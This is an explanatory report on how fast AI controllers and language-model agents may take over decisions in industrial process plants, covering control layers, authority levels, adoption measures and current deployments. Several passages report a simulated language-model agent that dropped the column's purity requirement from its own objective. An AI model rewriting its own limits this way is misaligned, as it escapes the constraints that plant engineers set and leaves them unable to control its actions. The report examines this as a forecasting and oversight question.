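# How Quickly AI Agents Will Take Over Industrial Process Control Decisions

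## How plants are controlled and which decisions people still make

Process control keeps the physical quantities in a plant, such as temperature, pressure, flow and liquid level, where they should be. Oil refineries, chemical plants, paper mills and power stations all depend on it. Most of it is automatic. Instruments take measurements, controllers compute corrections, and valves move in response. Human operators watch the process on screens in a control room and make the decisions that the automatic equipment leaves to them. In the 2020s a few companies began to give some of those decisions to AI systems. How quickly others will follow depends a good deal on the type of decision, because a plant's controls form layers, and people stopped making the decisions in some of those layers long ago.

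A distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point, shows all the layers in one piece of equipment. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a column that separates acetone, a solvent, from isopropanol, the alcohol that an upstream reactor turns into acetone. The mixture enters about halfway down a stack of ten trays. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, and the vapour rises from tray to tray, growing richer in acetone because acetone boils at a lower temperature. A water-cooled condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid, which collects in a drum. Pumps send part of that liquid away as product, about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour, and return the rest, called the reflux, to the top of the column, where it washes isopropanol out of the rising vapour.

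### From the valve to the optimizer

Five flows control this column. Steam controls the temperature at the bottom, reflux controls the temperature at the top, and cooling water controls the pressure. The two outgoing product flows control the liquid levels in the drum and at the base. A closed loop adjusts a valve automatically in response to a measurement, and the target value for that measurement is the loop's set point.

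In the first large continuous plants, about a century ago, people did all this by hand, with one operator for each valve, as Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, recounts. That soon became impractical. Simple automatic controllers came in during the 1920s, and in 1939 the Taylor Instrument Company brought out the first general-purpose controller of the type that still dominates, the PID controller. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, three corrections that the controller adds together:

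valve signal = b + K × [ e + (1/Ti) × (e accumulated over time) + Td × (rate of change of e) ]

Here e is the error (the set point minus the measurement), and b is the valve's resting position. The gain K sets how strongly the controller reacts to the current error. The integral term keeps growing while an error lasts, at a rate set by Ti, so the controller eliminates any steady error unless the valve reaches the end of its travel. The derivative term, scaled by Td, responds to how the error is changing and damps overshoot. Many controllers omit it, including those on the simulated column.

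The pressure at the top of that column has a set point of 1.0 bar, and its cooling-water valve normally stands about 60 percent open. K is −4.5 per bar and Ti is 12 minutes. If the pressure is 0.01 bar too high, the proportional term immediately opens the valve by 4.5 percentage points, and the integral term adds another 4.5 for every 12 minutes that the error persists. When Vyas and Mercangöz made the cooling water 3 K warmer, the pressure deviated from the set point by at most 0.011 bar, while the valve moved to about 69 percent open.

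A single poor correction in such a loop does little harm, since the next one follows within seconds. Poor tuning is worse, because it wastes energy or spoils product until somebody fixes it. According to Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, a typical continuous plant has between 500 and 5,000 of these basic controllers. A survey by their employer, Honeywell, around 2000 found that 97 percent of more than 11,000 controllers used PID. Second-by-second control has thus been automatic for decades, but operators had switched almost 30 percent of the sampled controllers to manual. Some of those were not needed at the time, such as one for a bypass used only at start-up. Many others were obsolete or had an operating problem that prevented automatic control.

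The loops run as programs on two types of equipment. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged industrial computer that reads its inputs, works through its program and sets its outputs many times a second. It suits switching logic, such as stopping a pump when a tank runs empty. Frey (2014) describes it in *Programmable Logic Controllers* as the main workhorse of industrial automation since the 1970s. A distributed control system (DCS) is the network of controllers and operator screens that runs a large continuous plant. Both carry out what engineers have programmed, so a mistake in the logic repeats at every pass until someone finds it.

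Single loops on a distillation column disturb each other. More reflux cools the top, but the extra liquid runs down and also cools the bottom. The bottom loop then adds steam, which sends up more vapour and warms the top again. Model predictive control (MPC) controls both ends together. Every few minutes, it uses a model of the column to calculate which sequence of moves would keep the controlled quantities closest to their targets without crossing any limit. It carries out only the first move, then recalculates from new measurements. Its moves are usually new set points for the PID loops underneath.

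In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) found that MPC cut accumulated deviation from target to about a seventh of PID's on a standard simulated column near its normal operating point. The MPC tuning that worked best near normal conditions failed when the column moved well away from them, because its model no longer fitted. A wrong move at this layer typically wastes steam or puts product outside its specification for some minutes or hours.

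Control targets come from a hierarchy of layers. Skogestad (2004), in *Control structure design for complete chemical plants*, describes the usual layers by time scale: seconds for the basic loops, minutes for supervisory control such as MPC, about an hour for optimizing one part of the plant, days for the whole site and weeks for scheduling. Each layer computes set points for the one below. For the column, the optimizer balances the value of purer acetone against the cost of the reflux and steam needed to produce it. Errors in this balance are hard to notice and expensive. In a high-purity column, a small temperature change at the end of the column corresponds to a large relative change in composition, and so in cost. Desborough and Miller put the energy bill of the main US process industries at about $30 billion a year around 2000, so one percent of waste cost about $300 million a year.

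Skogestad notes that layered control already runs most chemical plants with little modelling. A single large controller could in principle coordinate every valve, but he argues that building and tuning its model costs too much, and he did not expect faster computers to change this. AI could weaken that argument if it makes models cheap to build. For now, the argument favours new systems that fit into one layer and leave the others unchanged.

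### What operators and engineers still decide

Operators in refineries and chemical plants supervise the process and issue commands within written rules, as *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026) describes the job. They seldom steer the process directly, but Desborough and Miller reported that they made hundreds of interventions in a shift: changing a set point, switching a controller to manual, moving a valve themselves, or altering the limits and costs that an MPC works with. Many of these are small. For example, an operator who prefers a comfortable margin may keep the column's product purer than the customer pays for, and the plant loses a little money every hour without any visible fault.

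Faults require a different kind of judgment. If the pump returning reflux to the column stops, the temperature loop calls for more reflux than the pump can deliver, and the column drifts toward a shutdown even though nothing is wrong with the controller. An operator who recognizes the cause can fix the problem by starting the spare pump. If the condenser loses most of its cooling instead, the pressure loop opens the water valve all the way, but the pressure keeps rising and there is no spare condenser. The operator can cut production or change a set point, but Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single action they tried would save the run in four of their scenarios with this fault. The two faults may set off similar alarms, and the operator has minutes to tell them apart.

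In the simulation, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when nobody intervened. The total loss was $399,000, or roughly $22,000 per stop. These figures are based on assumed prices for a hypothetical plant, and a large refinery unit would lose far more.

A separate safety system backs up the operator. It has its own logic and preferably its own sensors, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state. In the simulated plant, it has eleven protective functions, called interlocks. If the column pressure reaches 1.35 bar, one of them stops the feed, the reactor heating and the steam, and opens the cooling water fully. It then stays latched until someone resets it, and neither the operator nor the ordinary controllers can override it. A needless shutdown loses production, but failing to shut down when necessary can kill people. Even a correct command can fail if a valve has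 jammed.

Start-ups and shutdowns combine all these difficulties. Plants go through them rarely, so people get little practice. MPC is usually off because it does not cope well with such a wide operating range, and the operator works through a procedure by hand. On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower. According to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an operator had closed the valve that should have let liquid out at the bottom, and the crew pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control-room display showed it at 7.9 feet and falling. A high-level alarm failed to sound, and the tower had no automatic device to stop the filling. Sixteen minutes later the overflow ignited. Fifteen people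 died, 180 were injured, and losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

The CSB mainly blamed the accident on years of cost-cutting, neglected equipment, inadequate training and a crew that was probably exhausted from working 12-hour shifts. It did not argue for taking the decision away from people. Most earlier start-ups of the unit had also produced high liquid levels, and nobody had investigated. An AI system relying on the same broken level gauge would have received the same false reading. It might have compared the flow in with the flow out, which the operators' display made hard to do, but a fairly simple program might have done so too.

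People also decide what the automatic layers do. Engineers choose which measurement controls which valve, write the PLC and DCS programs, set alarm limits and tune the controllers. They make these decisions less often than operators make theirs, but the effects last beyond the shift of the person who made them. Desborough and Miller give a typical example. A night-shift operator retunes a controller for maximum production in the cool air and tells nobody. The day shift, which wants to save energy, gets a string of alarms from the same controller, switches it to manual and spends the rest of the day adjusting it by hand.

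### Trained controllers and AI agents

Two different kinds of AI could make these decisions. The first, a trained controller, is a model that learns to run one process, often by reinforcement learning. In this method, the program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for how well the process behaved, and adjusts itself to score higher. The trained model converts measurements into valve positions or set points. It can act as fast as a PID loop, but it has no use outside the process it was trained on.

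The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) and the chemical maker JSR reported that such a controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. In this first notable success for a trained controller, it moved valves that staff had until then set by hand because neither PID nor the more advanced methods in use could control them. Yokogawa (2023) later announced that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted the technology at a chemical plant.

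An AI agent, by contrast, usually starts from a general-purpose language model that has not been trained on the column. Software gives the model a text description of the plant's state, along with alarms, equipment records and procedures. The model plans, picks an action from a permitted list, and checks the result. The agent is slower than a controller, taking seconds or longer per decision, and less predictable, because developers usually build some randomness into the output of language models. But it can handle information that reaches an operator as words and diagrams, such as an unfamiliar combination of alarms or a start-up procedure.

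The term "AI agent" can mean either a language-model agent or a reinforcement-learning controller. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports "AI agents" controlling a gas-treatment unit in Saudi Arabia, but they are reinforcement-learning controllers that Yokogawa trained on a simulator, so they are not evidence about language-model agents.

Trained controllers fit best in the basic loops and the supervisory layer, where decisions are frequent, numerical and easy to score. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) also describes learned models that could replace the MPC or the optimizer above it. AI agents fit slower decisions. In Rosenthal's simulation, a language model proposed new purity targets for the column every five minutes, and an MPC made the adjustments to reach them. This arrangement accumulated at most about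 36 percent of the error of the MPC alone when the column had to reach new targets away from its normal conditions, but about ten times as much error as the MPC alone when the task was to hold steady against a disturbance.

That split makes sense, because an MPC that already has the right targets doesn't need new ones, and a model that rewrites them every five minutes has many chances to do harm. Some of the harm came from runs in which the model dropped the purity requirement altogether, and adding one line to its instructions stopped this in a follow-up test.

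Vyas and Mercangöz tested agents on handling faults, which is normally the operator's job. The agents could change set points, cut production or start spare pumps, but could not override the safety system. With a check on each proposed action, three of the four language models tested cut plant stops from 18 to between five and eight. The simulation paused while the model computed its answer, whereas a real column would keep running. However, none of the four were among the strongest models of 2026, and three were small enough to run on an ordinary workstation. The results therefore probably understate how well an agent can diagnose faults and overstate how well it can keep up with a running process.

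Official advice is more cautious than either experiment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, places predictive machine-learning models in the plant's own control and supervision layers and language models mostly in the business networks above them. It advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Changes to the control logic are less settled. An agent doesn't have to draft a PLC program in real time, so speed is no obstacle, and CISA expects vendors to sell devices with AI features for "engineering and modifying control". An agent allowed to change the logic could strongly influence a valve without operating it directly. How far any of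 these systems may act without a person is a separate question from which layer it works in.

### The adoption curve

New technology tends to spread through an industry along an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow at first, because the product is unproven and only a few firms with a pressing problem will take the trouble. It speeds up as other firms see the technology work, suppliers learn to install it and prices fall. It levels off once the remaining plants have little to gain or cannot use the technology at all, which can happen far below 100 percent adoption. MPC became common in refining and petrochemicals by the end of the 1980s, and Skogestad notes that it then spread through the other process industries much more slowly than people in the 1990s had expected.

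Adoption can follow a different curve for each kind of decision. Plants might quickly adopt trained controllers for valves that operators now set by hand, while none lets an agent run a start-up. AI in process control is now at the bottom of the S-curve, where a technology that will end up in nearly every plant can look very much like one that will stall in a few.

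## Defining what counts as taking over

A forecaster has to define "taking over" before estimating how quickly it will happen, because people who agree on every fact about a plant can still disagree about how far AI has taken over. In November 2025, NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in process plants, surveyed participants at its user conference. Most placed themselves at Level 2 of a five-level scale of autonomy, according to ACHEMA's trade-fair report *From control loop to learning system*. Four months later, the equipment maker Schneider Electric published a survey of 400 energy and chemical executives, who rated their organizations at 3.52 out of 5 on average. Plants can't have changed that much in four months, so the two groups probably ran different plants or understood the levels differently.

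A question that events can settle has to specify what kind of authority counts, over which decisions, and in what share of which plants.

### Four levels of authority

An authority level is how far a system may act without a person. Four levels are enough for forecasting, and the simulated acetone column from the previous section can illustrate all four.

At the lowest level, the system advises. It calculates that the column could meet its specification with less reflux and suggests a new set point, which the operator enters or ignores. At the second level, it acts after approval. If the reflux pump fails, the system proposes starting the spare and does so once the operator presses a button. At the third level, it acts under supervision, changing the reflux set point itself while an operator watches and can switch it off. At the fourth level, it acts without continuous supervision. It adjusts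 the set point overnight with nobody at the screens and calls someone if the column leaves its approved range.

A simple test is what happens when the operator does nothing. If the system only advises or waits for approval, its proposal has no effect. At the two higher levels, the system changes the plant anyway. It is therefore natural to say that AI has taken over a decision once the operator moves from approving actions to supervising them.

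In practice, the line between approving an agent's proposals and supervising it can blur. An operator who receives 200 proposals in a 12-hour shift has less than four minutes for each, on top of the rest of the job, and may start accepting them unread. A low rejection rate is weak evidence of this, since operators have little reason to reject a good system's proposals. But if operators routinely accept within two seconds, they probably aren't checking, and the plant is closer to supervision than its procedures suggest.

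The decision must also be one that a person used to make. A trained controller that replaces a working PID loop changes the method of control but takes no decision from the operator. Yokogawa's controller on the Japanese distillation column counts because it replaced manual control.

An AI that can change the limits on a set point, or the objective used to choose it, has more control than one that can only choose the set point. When a system advises or acts after approval, it may propose a wider limit, but the proposal should go to the engineer responsible for that limit, not just to whoever is on shift. Under supervision, the AI chooses set points within a range. The operator can narrow that range or switch the system off, but only engineers can widen the range. Without continuous supervision, people have to fix the range and the objective in advance, because nobody is at the screens to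 notice a bad change.

Industry advice is similar. In an interview for BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), Russ Ford of the automation supplier Honeywell says people should stay in the loop for changes to the operating envelope, even where agents do the routine work. ACHEMA's report also leaves targets and operating limits to people.

An AI that can rewrite its own limits or objectives has a further kind of authority, which a forecast should count separately. This can happen by accident, as when Rosenthal's language model dropped the purity requirement.

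### How the published scales compare

Three published scales come close to these levels. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has four levels that run from human control to human-out-of-the-loop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027, uses five, starting with Level 0 for no AI. The German government-backed network Plattform Industrie 4.0 has a six-level scale, which ZVEI's *Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Automation* (2021) reproduces. The nearest equivalents are:

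| Authority level | If the operator does nothing | Guideline for Trustworthy AI | NRC | Plattform Industrie 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | No change | Human control | Level 1 or 2 | Level 1 |
| Acts after approval | No change | Human-in-the-loop | Between Levels 2 and 3 | Level 3, when problems occur |
| Acts under supervision | AI acts while a person watches | Human-on-the-loop | Level 3 | Level 4 |
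| Acts without continuous supervision | AI acts and nobody watches | Human-out-of-the-loop | Level 4 | Level 4 or 5 |

Some levels do not fit exactly. At the NRC's Level 2, a person both vets the recommendation and carries it out, so no level exactly describes a system that acts when a person presses a button. The NRC's Level 4 rules out any reliance on people, which would exclude a plant with an engineer on call. On the German scale, the AI stays within defined boundaries at Level 4, but those boundaries may shift at Level 5.

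The scales most familiar in the process industries measure how automated a plant is, whether or not AI does the automating. ARC Advisory Group, a consultancy, puts PID loops at Level 2 and batch controllers that can handle most abnormal conditions at Level 3. A Level 4 plant might detect that a pump is about to fail and switch to the standby. Only a Level 5 plant can run without people. ARC adds that different parts of one plant are likely to be at different levels, so a single number for the whole plant hides those differences.

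*Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, adapts ARC's scale for NAMUR and WIB, another association of plant users. In its example, a chemical plant can rise from Level 2 to Level 4 without AI. The plant reaches Level 3 by installing MPC and other advanced control, and Level 4 with automation that recognizes whether the plant is starting up, running or shutting down and responds accordingly.

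Yokogawa's *IA2IA, what it means* requires components at Level 3 to learn and adapt to situations nobody programmed. A refinery that has run MPC since the 1980s could therefore be at Level 3 by Litjens and colleagues' definition but at Level 2 by Yokogawa's. At Level 5, Yokogawa's final stage, the system is also responsible for all safety-critical functions, but ACHEMA's report expects even an autonomous plant to keep a separate safety layer, as the safety standard IEC 61511 provides. Plants might therefore never reach Yokogawa's Level 5, however good AI became.

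A higher level may also mean that a system does more kinds of work without any less supervision. On the scale for particle accelerators in *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (2026), a Level 3 machine runs itself in stable conditions and needs operators only when its goals or boundary conditions change. Level 4 extends automation to all major procedures, including setup, but operators start and supervise them. National Highways' *Autonomy Capability Levels*, a British scale for construction machines, avoids this problem by scoring observing, understanding, deciding, acting and responsibility separately. An advisory system could then score high on deciding and low on acting. The ISO (2025) standard that defines levels of automation and autonomy for earth-moving machinery is less helpful because it sets no requirements.

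Averaging levels adds another error. Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* explains that Schneider Electric converted the surveyed executives' average rating of 3.52 out of 5 into "70% autonomy". By the same arithmetic, a plant with nothing beyond PID loops would be 40 percent autonomous. The ratings themselves are also doubtful. In the same survey, 8 percent of UK organizations described themselves as fully autonomous, which Electrical Times' *New Schneider Electric research finds UK industry lags in autonomous operations* (2026) reports was the lowest figure recorded. Yet when Schneider Electric announced its Middle East results, it described the global energy sector as typically at Level 1 or 2.

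### Choosing the measure

Even with the authority level fixed, "share" can mean several things. The share of plants with any AI control at that level is the easiest to find out and the first to rise, but it counts a refinery with one AI-controlled valve the same as one that AI runs almost entirely.

Measuring adoption by share of output gives large plants more weight than counting plants does. If the ten largest of 100 plants make 40 percent of the product and adopt first, adoption is 10 percent by plants and 40 percent by output. Measuring by output also counts a plant's whole production even if AI controls only one column.

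The share of new installations shows where the market is heading. It can be much higher than the share of all equipment in use, because plants keep control equipment for a long time.

The share of control decisions comes closest to measuring a takeover, but it is hard to count. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) offers one way, by dividing a process into segments and seeing which still need a person. Counting set-point changes is less reliable because an AI can raise its share by making more of them. At the pace of Rosenthal's language model, an AI would propose new targets 144 times in a 12-hour shift, while a human operator might leave them unchanged all day.

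Counting the hours that an AI controls each set point measures how much it has taken over. Suppose operators are responsible for 40 set points on a unit that runs 8,000 hours a year, which makes 320,000 set-point hours. If an AI controls ten of those set points for 6,000 hours each, its share is 60,000 of the 320,000 hours, or about 19 percent. The "any use" measure would count the same unit as an adopter. Faults and start-ups need a separate count because they take up few hours but matter a great deal.

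Such measures can differ widely, as they did for machine tools in the mid-1980s. In numerical control (NC), a program rather than a machinist guides the tool. *CIM Diffusion* (Tchijov, 1987) put NC machines at about 5 percent of the machine tools installed in US metalworking. They made up 6 percent of the machine tools produced, but 45 percent of that production by value (more than 50 percent, according to the paper's foreword). The production figures cover newly built machine tools, not the goods made with them.

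Price accounts for the gap between 6 and 45 percent. An NC metal-cutting machine cost 13 times as much as a conventional one on average. If 6 of every 100 new machines are NC, their share by value is:

(6 × 13) / (6 × 13 + 94 × 1) = 78 / 172 ≈ 45 percent

A 1985 prediction that numerical control (NC) would reach 40 percent by 1990 would already have been correct if measured by value of production, but far off if measured by machines installed. For AI, the share by value could instead be lower than the share by installations, because software may cost little compared with the equipment it controls.

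The NC share also depends on the age of the machines counted. In 1983, NC machines were 17.3 percent of machine tools less than five years old, 0.8 percent of those at least 20 years old and 4.7 percent of the total. The first figure is roughly the NC share of new installations, and it is almost three times the 6 percent share of production. Imports probably explain much of that difference, because the production figure reflects the output of American toolmakers, while most of the NC machines that US factories installed in the 1980s came from abroad.

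Even figures for the same machines disagreed. Between 1968 and 1973, the number of installed NC metal-cutting machines rose by 13,000, although US makers shipped only about 10,000 and foreign trade was still unimportant. Tchijov also listed a direct measure of how much work had moved to NC, the share of metalworking output made with it, but official statistics didn't include it. Forecasters of AI in process control may face the same problem, which is a good reason to name the data source before forecasting.

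### Three sample questions

Each of these questions has a threshold, a date, a population and a source. The thresholds are illustrations, not predictions.

1. By December 31, 2030, will the NRC have approved an AI system at its Level 3 or 4 for at least one commercial power reactor in the United States? The NRC's public licensing records would settle it.

2. In November 2030, will at least 25 percent of the plants represented at NAMUR's user conference report that an AI system changed set points or valve positions without prior approval on at least 90 days of normal production in the past year? A conference survey with that wording and one answer per plant would settle it. If NAMUR doesn't ask, the question is void.

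3. During 2031, at the ten US refineries with the largest capacity in 2026, will AI systems acting without prior approval account for at least 20 percent of set-point hours on the crude-oil distillation units? Only set points that operators chose by hand in 2026 count. Control-system logs would settle it, if the companies agreed in advance to let an independent auditor collect them.

The nuclear question is the easiest to settle but reveals the least about refineries. The NRC's plan anticipated licence applications involving AI within a few years, but a single approval could come long before AI was widely used, or long after other industries had adopted it. The refinery question is much closer to what people want to know. Outsiders have no access to the logs needed to answer it, but a company could already investigate its own plants.

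The 90-day condition in the NAMUR question excludes pilots such as Yokogawa's 35-day run in 2022. Pilots shouldn't count because specialists may be standing by during a trial, and the company can stop using the system afterwards. Plans are even weaker evidence. According to ACHEMA's report, BASF is moving a "high double-digit number" of plants toward autonomy, but each plant should count only once it passes the test.

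The words "without prior approval" exclude advice, which vendors often describe as if it were control. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, has an AI platform that "autonomously monitors critical equipment", which is not the same as running it. BizTech's article calls the relabelling of ordinary analytics or copilots as agents "agentwashing". Remote operation can also be mistaken for AI control. In an example from Yokogawa's *An autonomous plant requires more than just technology*, two people run 15 plants from a distance, which they could do without any AI closing a loop.

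"AI system" also needs a definition, or the count will include MPC, which is decades old. The NRC calls a system autonomous when both the timing and the choice of its actions result from training an algorithm on data, and automated when it follows rules that people wrote. That distinction works for a simple interlock but less well for MPC, because engineers often fit its model to data from plant tests. It is safer to list the technologies. Trained controllers and language-model agents count, in separate tallies, while PID and conventional MPC don't. If an agent chooses targets and an MPC carries them out, only the choice of targets counts.

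Some cases will remain unclear. ACHEMA reports that the fertilizer plant SOCAR Carbamide has "closed-loop, autonomous process control" and 21 percent higher throughput, but doesn't name the control method. Until the company names it, a careful forecaster would record the plant as unknown.

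## Measuring how much authority AI has in plants today

By late 2026, companies had publicly described only a handful of plants where an AI system changes the process without prior approval. The best documented is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a trained controller has operated two valves on a distillation column for more than four years. Most other systems that vendors call autonomous either advise operators or are still on trial. Language-model agents have even less authority. They have controlled laboratory heaters and simulated columns, but none of the companies below has disclosed using a language model to choose set points or valve positions in a running commercial plant.

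### Two valves at ENEOS Materials

Yokogawa and JSR ran their 35-day test on the Yokkaichi column. It now belongs to ENEOS Materials, which took over JSR's synthetic-rubber business in April 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat and steam supply its energy.

Before the plant installed the AI, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). That is almost 100 rounds of adjustments a day. They were trying to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, but rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

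Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the team looked for a job that still needed frequent manual work and left alone the loops where PID or more advanced control already worked well. The controller learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its choices with live data and with past operating records, including those from times when problems occurred. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers couldn't explain the model's behaviour, or saw no clear energy benefit, they retrained it.

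For the next six months it only recommended valve positions, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. On January 17, 2022, the team let it move the valves itself. It ran for 840 hours, until February 21, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Fixed rules limited its moves, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off at any time. That puts it at the third authority level, acting under supervision.

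Operators were less relaxed than this record suggests. Plant staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that several operators phoned a member of the production team during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, and that they later became comfortable with it. Still, an operator who asks permission before stopping the AI is a weaker check than the written procedure implies, at least during the phone call.

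The controller resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. In 2026 Sakura reported more than four years of operation with no problems caused by the model. The controller keeps the liquid level within 5 percent of the target, and the staff would like to reduce that to 2 percent.

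The companies also reported that the AI cut steam use by 40 percent compared with manual control, but a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement limits this figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was a quarter of the column's steam, its total steam use would have fallen by only 10 percent (0.40 × 0.25). The saving may well be worth having, but the 40 percent figure does not apply to a whole plant.

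The accounts disagree about whether the model changed after a shutdown, which matters for how easily the technology could spread. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. The later case study describes a new, more stable version starting up in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. But if plants have to revise their models whenever they change their equipment, each controller will need maintenance for as long as it is used, and a plant with 50 of them would need a team to do it.

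Nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked the results. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article, and European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* attributes its claims to the companies. But ENEOS Materials has kept the controller running for four years and sent its own manager to talk about it, which it is unlikely to have done if the controller were spoiling the product. The case is good evidence that a trained controller can hold limited authority for years, but much weaker evidence of how much money that saves.

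The project also gives a rough idea of how long adoption takes. It began in August 2020 and took 17 months to reach closed-loop control of two valves and 31 months to reach formal adoption, with a government subsidy and an enthusiastic customer. Later projects should go faster, because this one was the first of its kind and the pandemic kept the two teams from meeting in person. But the six months of advice also gave operators time to trust the model, and better software won't necessarily shorten that period.

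The scope is small. If operators set 40 values by hand on a unit, an AI that controlled two of them full time would have a 5 percent share. Staff at Yokkaichi wanted to try the technology next on the downstream polymerization plant, which they expected to be difficult, but when Sakura spoke in 2026, he was still describing the one column.

### Grading the other deployments

The table grades the better-known systems by what the AI does, how far it may act, and whether it is in routine use.

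| System | What the AI does | Authority level | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa controller at ENEOS Materials, Japan | Moves two valves on one column | Acts under supervision | Running |
| Yokogawa controllers at Aramco, Saudi Arabia | Control a gas-treatment unit | Acts, probably under supervision | Reported in operation |
| Google data-center cooling | Adjusts cooling equipment | Acts under supervision | In operation by 2018 |
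| Honeywell Experion Cognition at Borouge, Abu Dhabi | Detects and handles abnormal situations | Acts, using responses that experts approved beforehand | Trial completed |
| Yokogawa control-room AI at Borouge, Abu Dhabi | Control-room operations | Unclear | Trial announced |
| Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS, Germany and Belgium | Recommends operating points | Advises | Running |
| Honeywell Experion Operations Assistant | Warns operators of coming problems | Advises | On sale after pilots |
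| Emerson's agents | Help with simulation and planning | Advises, outside the control system | Announced |

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, has the clearest example of AI that gives advice in routine production. Evonik reported in its company magazine in November 2026 that the COMPAS system is in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One use is to reduce the costly safety margin on purity when producing 1-butene, a chemical raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules.

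A conventional simulation can find a better operating point but is too slow to use during a shift. The COMPAS team therefore simulated more than a million operating scenarios in advance and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The system reads live process data and displays a recommendation on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to follow it.

In the first applications, specific steam consumption fell by about 6 percent and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8 percent. The 6 percent figure and the 40 percent at ENEOS Materials have different bases, so they don't show which plant saved more steam.

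COMPAS could be closer to closed-loop control than its grade suggests. It already calculates from live data, and ENEOS Materials took the operator out of the step after only six months of operator-approved advice. How close COMPAS is depends largely on how often Evonik's operators follow its recommendations. If they accept nearly all of them, keeping a person in between does little except protect against the rare bad one. That protection may be reason enough to keep the operator, because the model would be least reliable at operating points outside the range of the million simulations.

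Counting every product called an "agent" can overstate how much authority AI has in plants. *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026) reported on December 1 that Emerson, one of the largest automation suppliers, was adding agents to Aspen HYSYS, which engineers use to simulate processes, and Unified PIMS, which is planning software. Emerson describes the first tools on the underlying platform as "decision-support advisors". None of this gives an agent control of a valve. The agents could still influence the plant indirectly, because production plans shape the targets that operators and optimizers work toward, but a forecaster should record them as advice on planning.

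AI has controlled data-center cooling for longer than it has controlled chemical plants. In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that an AI system was directly controlling cooling in several Google data centers. An earlier version had given operators recommendations since 2016. Every five minutes, the 2018 system read thousands of sensors and chose the actions it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checked each action before carrying it out, and operators could take back control. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent.

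This is an encouraging precedent for closed-loop AI, and it explains why Yokogawa claimed a first only for chemical plants. But Google owned the AI, the buildings and the data, whereas a refinery that buys its AI from a supplier has to negotiate access to data and responsibility for accidents. More can also go wrong at a refinery than in a data center, including explosions.

Ordinary buildings are not far ahead either. In October 2026, Honeywell launched Forge Cognition, an AI platform for running facilities. *AI platform for facility operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) reports a pilot at the chipmaker Nvidia's Voyager campus. In *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Honeywell's chief technology officer says the product has an autonomous mode, but people will run it for now.

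### Is the Borouge system running?

Borouge, a petrochemical producer in Abu Dhabi, has attracted more attention than any of these. It announced that it had completed a proof of concept of Honeywell's Experion Cognition at its Ruwais complex after trials in 2025. When Honeywell introduced the product in June 2026, Jim Masso, the head of its process-automation business, said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production".

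Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), however, describes the installation as a live proof of concept. Borouge's next steps were to demonstrate the technology further and assess how to extend it, according to both that article and GCC Business News' *Borouge advances AI autonomous operations at Ruwais*. In June, Honeywell (2026) still expected commercial sales to begin in the third quarter. In November, Borouge announced a target for the value it hopes to get from AI across its operations, according to TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026), but that target is not evidence that this system is running.

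The system has therefore worked in a live plant, but the evidence suggests a completed trial rather than routine operation. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* also describes the advertised gains as potential, with downtime cut by 20 percent, efficiency up to 20 percent higher and operating costs up to 15 percent lower. A forecaster should leave Borouge out of the count of plants running such systems and check again in a year.

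A count of announcements could also include Ruwais twice. In August 2025, Borouge said it would work with Yokogawa on a separate proof of concept there, which it expected to produce the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room (Borouge, 2025). It described its work with Honeywell in almost the same words.

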